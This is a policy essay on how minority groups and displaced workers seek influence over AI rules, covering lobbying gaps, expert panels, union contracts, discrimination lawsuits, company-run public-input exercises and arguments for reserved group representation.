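The gap in lobbying spending remained in 2026. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted $41.8 million from 11 technology companies and their trade associations between January and June. Over the same six months, the Leadership Conference reported $460,000 and the Legal Defense Fund reported $140,000, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. The companies and trade associations spent about 70 times as much as the two civil rights organisations combined. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

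Smaller AI companies are catching up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The companies have different goals, and some favour more oversight.

These totals cover every subject a group lobbies on. The Leadership Conference's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 lists subjects from school discipline to the census. Its entries on AI include support for the AI Civil Rights Act and opposition to a ban on state AI rules. The organisation also opposed the Labor Department's withdrawal of a planned rule on collecting unemployment insurance data, a position that could help people who lose their jobs. But it marked labour and welfare as subjects it no longer lobbied on. It had only five core lobbyists and faced an administration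 that was ending diversity programmes, so it may have had little choice.

Wealthy interests do not always get the AI rules they want. Several technology companies and investors wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike such a ban from a budget bill, and in December Congress also left it out of the annual defence bill. State governors of both parties and children's safety groups had opposed the ban alongside civil rights organisations, so minority groups were part of a much larger coalition. President Trump then signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Brown (2026) reports in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* that advocates still feared federal policy would keep states from acting against discriminatory AI.

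### Expert panels and standards bodies

Officials choose who sits on an expert panel, and they can dissolve it. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security appointed 22 people to an AI safety board, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, and the heads of the Leadership Conference and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. In January 2025 the new administration ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, so the civil rights leaders lost their seats.

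A panel can also include critics and override them. In 2018 the EU appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained that only four were ethicists and that industry dominated the group. He had helped draw up a list of uses that Europe should never allow, and said the final text replaced these "red lines" with softer "critical concerns".

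California's panel had a clearer effect on law. The state published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and received more than 60 responses. Academia, industry and non-governmental organisations each sent at least a quarter of them, and few came from anyone else. Lawmakers drew on the report for a 2025 law that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans.

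Standards bodies turn general legal duties into technical requirements. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard is generally presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers. Volunteers write these standards over several years, usually at their employers' expense. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, examined the 143 members of the main committee in early 2025 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society.

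In 2024 a United Nations advisory body examined seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a global dialogue open to all governments. These give poorer countries a voice, but governments speak there for whole nations, so a Dalit clerk in India or a Roma factory worker in Slovakia still depends on a government in which her group may have little influence.

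### Collective bargaining

Unions can win protection without a new law by negotiating with employers. The Culinary Union in Las Vegas represents about 60,000 hotel and casino workers, most of them immigrants and more than half of them Latino. After it threatened to strike in 2023, the largest casino companies agreed to give advance notice of new technology and to pay severance of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates a job. Most of the workers protected by the contract belong to minorities, though it does not mention race.

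Non-citizens can usually join a union, vote on its contracts and stand for office in it. Since 1972, German law has let foreign workers vote and stand in works council elections on equal terms with Germans. Works councils represent a firm's employees, and a 2021 reform lets them bring in an expert, at the employer's expense, to assess AI that the firm wants to introduce. These arrangements come closer than national elections do to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

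Few American workers have such a channel. In 2024, 11.8% of Black workers belonged to unions, compared with 9.6% of White workers and 8.5% of both Asian and Hispanic workers. Membership is much rarer in private companies than in government, and most clerks in insurance or retail firms have no union. Some people who help to build AI are also hard to organise. Akanegbu cites a 2025 report on American workers who label data and check models' answers, often on temporary terms through subcontractors. These arrangements make it harder for them to influence the technology companies that ultimately pay for their work.

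### Lawsuits

A lawsuit lets one person force a company to respond, and a judge's ruling can bind others. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, sued Workday for discrimination in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. Workday denies that its software discriminates and argued that the employers made the decisions. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim.

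The case could make software vendors responsible for bias without any new law. But lawsuits like this are slow, and Mobley was still gathering evidence more than two years after he sued. The ruling that let other people join the case covered age discrimination, not race discrimination. In April 2025, President Trump also told federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate impact, the legal principle that a practice can be discriminatory if it harms one group more without good reason, even if nobody intended it. Private plaintiffs can still use that principle, but with less help from the government.

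People who lose their jobs to AI have a weaker legal claim than Mobley's. Suppose an insurer replaces 200 clerks with software, and 40% of the clerks are Black compared with 15% of its other staff. The clerks could argue that the layoffs fell more heavily on Black workers. The insurer would reply that it cut the jobs the software could do, and courts often accept such business reasons. The clerks would have a stronger case if the insurer had kept some of them and chosen unfairly whom to keep.

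### Public-input exercises run by AI companies

AI companies also write rules for how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles used to train a chatbot. The organisers balanced the sample by age, gender, income and region, but not by race. Participants voted on each other's statements and could add their own. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

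The software grouped participants by how they voted and favoured statements that every opinion group supported. In simplified form, it scored statement $s$ by:

$$C(s) = \prod_g \frac{1 + a_g}{2 + n_g}$$

In opinion group $g$, $n_g$ people voted on the statement and $a_g$ of them agreed. The score is roughly the product of the share who agreed in each group.

Whether this protects a racial minority depends on how its members vote. Suppose Black participants make up 12% of each of two large opinion groups, and they all support a statement that 30% of the other participants support. Agreement in each group is then 38%, and the statement scores about 0.15 (0.38 × 0.38). A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81. If Black participants instead vote differently enough to form their own opinion group, a statement that they all support and 30% of the others support still scores only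 0.30. But a statement that 90% of the others and only 10% of Black participants support scores 0.09. Under this method, a distinct minority can therefore block a rule that the majority wants, but it cannot get a rule adopted that only the minority wants.

Something like this happened in the exercise. The statements that failed to win agreement across the groups included one that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and one that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The statements the groups agreed on overlapped by about half with the constitution Anthropic had written itself, and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

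Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The two scored about equally on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a standard test covering nine characteristics, including race. So minorities may have benefited even though a statement about marginalised groups failed. These were research models, but Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its commercial models.

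Another approach is to start by consulting minority groups. For *STELA* (2024), a team led by Google DeepMind researchers held discussions with African American, Latino, Southeast Asian and female participants in the United States and wrote chatbot rules based on what they said. These rules differed from those that developers had written. OpenAI consulted more broadly in 2025, asking about 1,000 people in several countries to judge chatbot answers. It then changed parts of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but declined some other changes that participants favoured.

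In each case the company chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. The questions were about how a chatbot should talk to its users. A clerk who answered them could have helped make Claude more polite, but she would have gained no say over whether her employer uses it to replace her.

### Demands of other minority organisations

Black organisations' demands predate chatbots. Joint Center's *Workforce Policy* cites a 2017 finding that 27% of African American workers were in 30 occupations at high risk of automation. Spencer Overton, then the think tank's president, wanted planners to consider racial equity from the start. BlackPressUSA's *Responsible AI Development Requires a Seat at the Table for Black America* (2026) points out that few Black Americans are present where companies and officials shape AI, though it already affects Black workers.

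Latino and Asian American leaders have mostly raised issues other than job displacement. In *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays published by the Leadership Conference, Juan Proaño of the League of United Latin American Citizens writes about protecting Latino civil rights from algorithms, and John C. Yang writes about surveillance by immigration authorities. The other essays cover access to jobs, disability, data centres, state law and elections. No essay in the collection is mainly about displacement.

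The European Network Against Racism, which campaigns against discrimination towards Roma and other minorities, joined other organisations in asking the EU to ban AI that predicts crime. Amnesty International had reported such discrimination by police in 2020, when it found that sensors in the Dutch city of Roermond were used to pick out cars linked to Eastern Europeans as possible thieves. The AI Act now bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not ban predictions about places, so the campaigners got only part of what they asked for.

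Indigenous peoples have a stronger legal basis for a say than other minorities do. The ILO's Convention 169, which about two dozen countries have ratified, requires governments to consult them before taking measures that may affect them directly. The consultation must aim at agreement but does not give them a veto. In Brazil, which has ratified the convention, members of the Anacé people objected in 2025 that officials had not properly consulted them about a data centre for TikTok in the state of Ceará. The right applies much more clearly to a building near Indigenous land than to a national AI law, which affects everyone and may not count as affecting Indigenous people directly.

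Some Indigenous groups seek a say over AI by controlling their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, recorded hundreds of hours of the Māori language, built its own speech recognition software and refused to sell the recordings to outside companies. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out principles based on similar ideas, including a people's authority to control data about itself. Withholding data gives a group something to bargain with, as withholding labour does for a union. Clerks would gain little from this tactic, because AI companies can learn how to do clerical work from countless ordinary documents.

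### What the laws cover and what displaced workers need

American states have done more than Congress about AI and discrimination at work. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and has banned uses that have a discriminatory effect. California adopted similar rules for automated hiring systems in 2025. Texas bans AI intentionally designed to discriminate, but does not treat unequal results alone as proof of intent. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024, but its lawmakers delayed it in 2025 after companies objected.

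New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, with the results broken down by race and sex. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found that only 18 of 391 employers had published an audit. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their software, so those without a published audit were not necessarily breaking it.

Other AI laws address catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. California requires developers of the most powerful models to explain how they guard against these risks, and the EU requires such developers to assess and reduce them. Neither kind of law does much for people who lose their jobs.

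| What a displaced American worker needs | What exists |
|---|---|
| Warning | 60 days' notice of large layoffs at firms with at least 100 employees, whatever the cause |
| Proof that AI was the reason | Almost nothing; New York State added a box to its layoff form in 2025, and no employer ticked it in the first months |
| Income | Unemployment insurance, for people with enough work history |
| A route to another job | General retraining schemes |
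| Fair treatment in the next application | Civil rights law, and AI rules in some states |
| A say before the employer buys the software | Union contracts, where they exist |

AI discrimination laws mainly help with the fifth of these needs. They would help a Black secretary if a biased program rejected her job application, but not if no one was hiring secretaries.

Akanegbu doubts that retraining fills the gap. After months among training providers and Black job seekers in Atlanta, she concluded that "AI literacy" was too vague for workers to know which skills they needed. Programmes won funding while secure work remained out of reach. She stresses the importance of workers' power over their jobs, since someone with a union and employer-paid training can approach retraining very differently from someone who could be dismissed next week.

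Lack of voice is one explanation for why the laws don't meet these needs. Civil rights groups, which have lawyers, allies in Congress and decades of experience with discrimination cases, obtained laws on discrimination. Safety researchers and AI companies sat on the panels that shaped the laws on catastrophic risk. The laws gave almost nothing to displaced clerks, who have no organisation of their own.

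Minority organisations had some voice, but they mostly used it to ask for action on bias rather than job losses. Bias was the more familiar problem and had better evidence. Few job losses can yet be proven to come from AI, so it's not surprising that lawmakers have acted slowly. Cost matters too, since a safety report or bias audit costs the government little, while replacing a year of lost wages for 100,000 workers at $40,000 each would cost $4 billion. Local officials backed retraining by a wide margin but expected to make few decisions about AI.

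The union contracts suggest that bargaining power helps workers win protection more than having a voice does. The casino workers, like the dockworkers who went on strike in 2024, won protection while their employers still needed them. A seat at a quarterly meeting with congressional leaders would not give clerks the same leverage, but organisations such as the NAACP could use it to ask for displacement aid if their members start to demand it.

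### Should minority groups have their own representatives?

If minority groups are rarely present when people write AI rules, one remedy is to reserve places for them. The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) that oppressed groups should have their own representation, including a veto over policies that directly affect them. She thought people in a dominant group tend to mistake their own experience for everyone's.

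Jane Mansbridge (1999) made a more limited case, arguing that representatives who share a group's experience help most under certain conditions. One is when distrust leads people to speak more openly to someone from their own group. Another is when the group's interests on an issue have not yet taken shape, so voters cannot choose a candidate by her promises and have to rely on how they expect her to react to something new. The issue of AI and jobs fits the second condition well, because the parties have not settled their positions and many Black adults are unsure how AI will affect them.

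Some evidence suggests that shared background changes how politicians behave. David Broockman (2013) emailed American state legislators under a Black man's name, asking for help with unemployment benefits. When the writer appeared to live far outside the district and so could not vote for them, non-Black legislators became much less likely to reply. The drop was much smaller among Black legislators. The experiment only tested help with one person's problem, and legislators who answer such an email may not vote for larger benefits.

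India offers a test on a larger scale because it reserves seats in its state legislatures for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. Rohini Pande (2003) found that states with more reserved seats directed more resources to these groups, such as government jobs for Scheduled Castes and welfare spending for Scheduled Tribes. Francesca Jensenius (2015) compared individual constituencies and found that by 2001, reserved constituencies were no more developed than similar unreserved ones, and their Scheduled Caste residents were no better off relative to others. Both results can be right if legislators in reserved seats influence policy across a state but have little power to favour their own voters. These legislators also belong to parties, which need votes from every caste.

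Critics object that members of a group do not all share the same interests. OpenSecrets reports that about 15% of Black voters, including one in five Black men, chose Trump in 2024. In Memphis, the mayor who welcomed xAI's data centre is Black, and so is Justin Pearson, the state representative who is one of its best-known opponents. Robots and older software put Black men at more risk than Black women, while AI threatens the clerical work that many Black women do. One "Black representative" on an AI panel could hardly speak for all Black people. Young replied that representatives should bring a group's perspective, meaning the questions its members tend to ask, and need not agree on the answers. This approach works better with several representatives than with one.

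The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò (2022) raises a harder problem, which he calls elite capture. The people invited to speak for a group are usually its most successful members, and their interests can differ from those of the rest. A Black law professor on an advisory board may never have worked as a clerk. This matters for AI because the Black and Latino professionals most likely to be invited are also among those most likely to gain from the technology. Inviting displaced workers would reduce the problem. Organisers would have to pay them for their time and perhaps choose them by lot, as courts choose jurors.

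Participation can also be for show. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, warned in 1969 that officials often consult poor residents without giving them power over the decision. Mona Sloane and colleagues applied the criticism to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), arguing that companies can use people's unpaid contributions to make a product look fairer. Metzinger's experience on the EU panel and the dissolution of the American safety board give some support to this view.

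Supporters can answer that a seat with little power is still worth having, because a member who sees the drafts can warn others and publicise what the panel ignored, as Metzinger did. But the member's presence may make a bad decision look fair. A group can limit that risk by setting conditions before it joins, such as a published reply to each of its proposals and the right to issue a dissent. If the organisers refuse, it can decline to join and instead pursue a lawsuit or a union contract, which can force a company to act.
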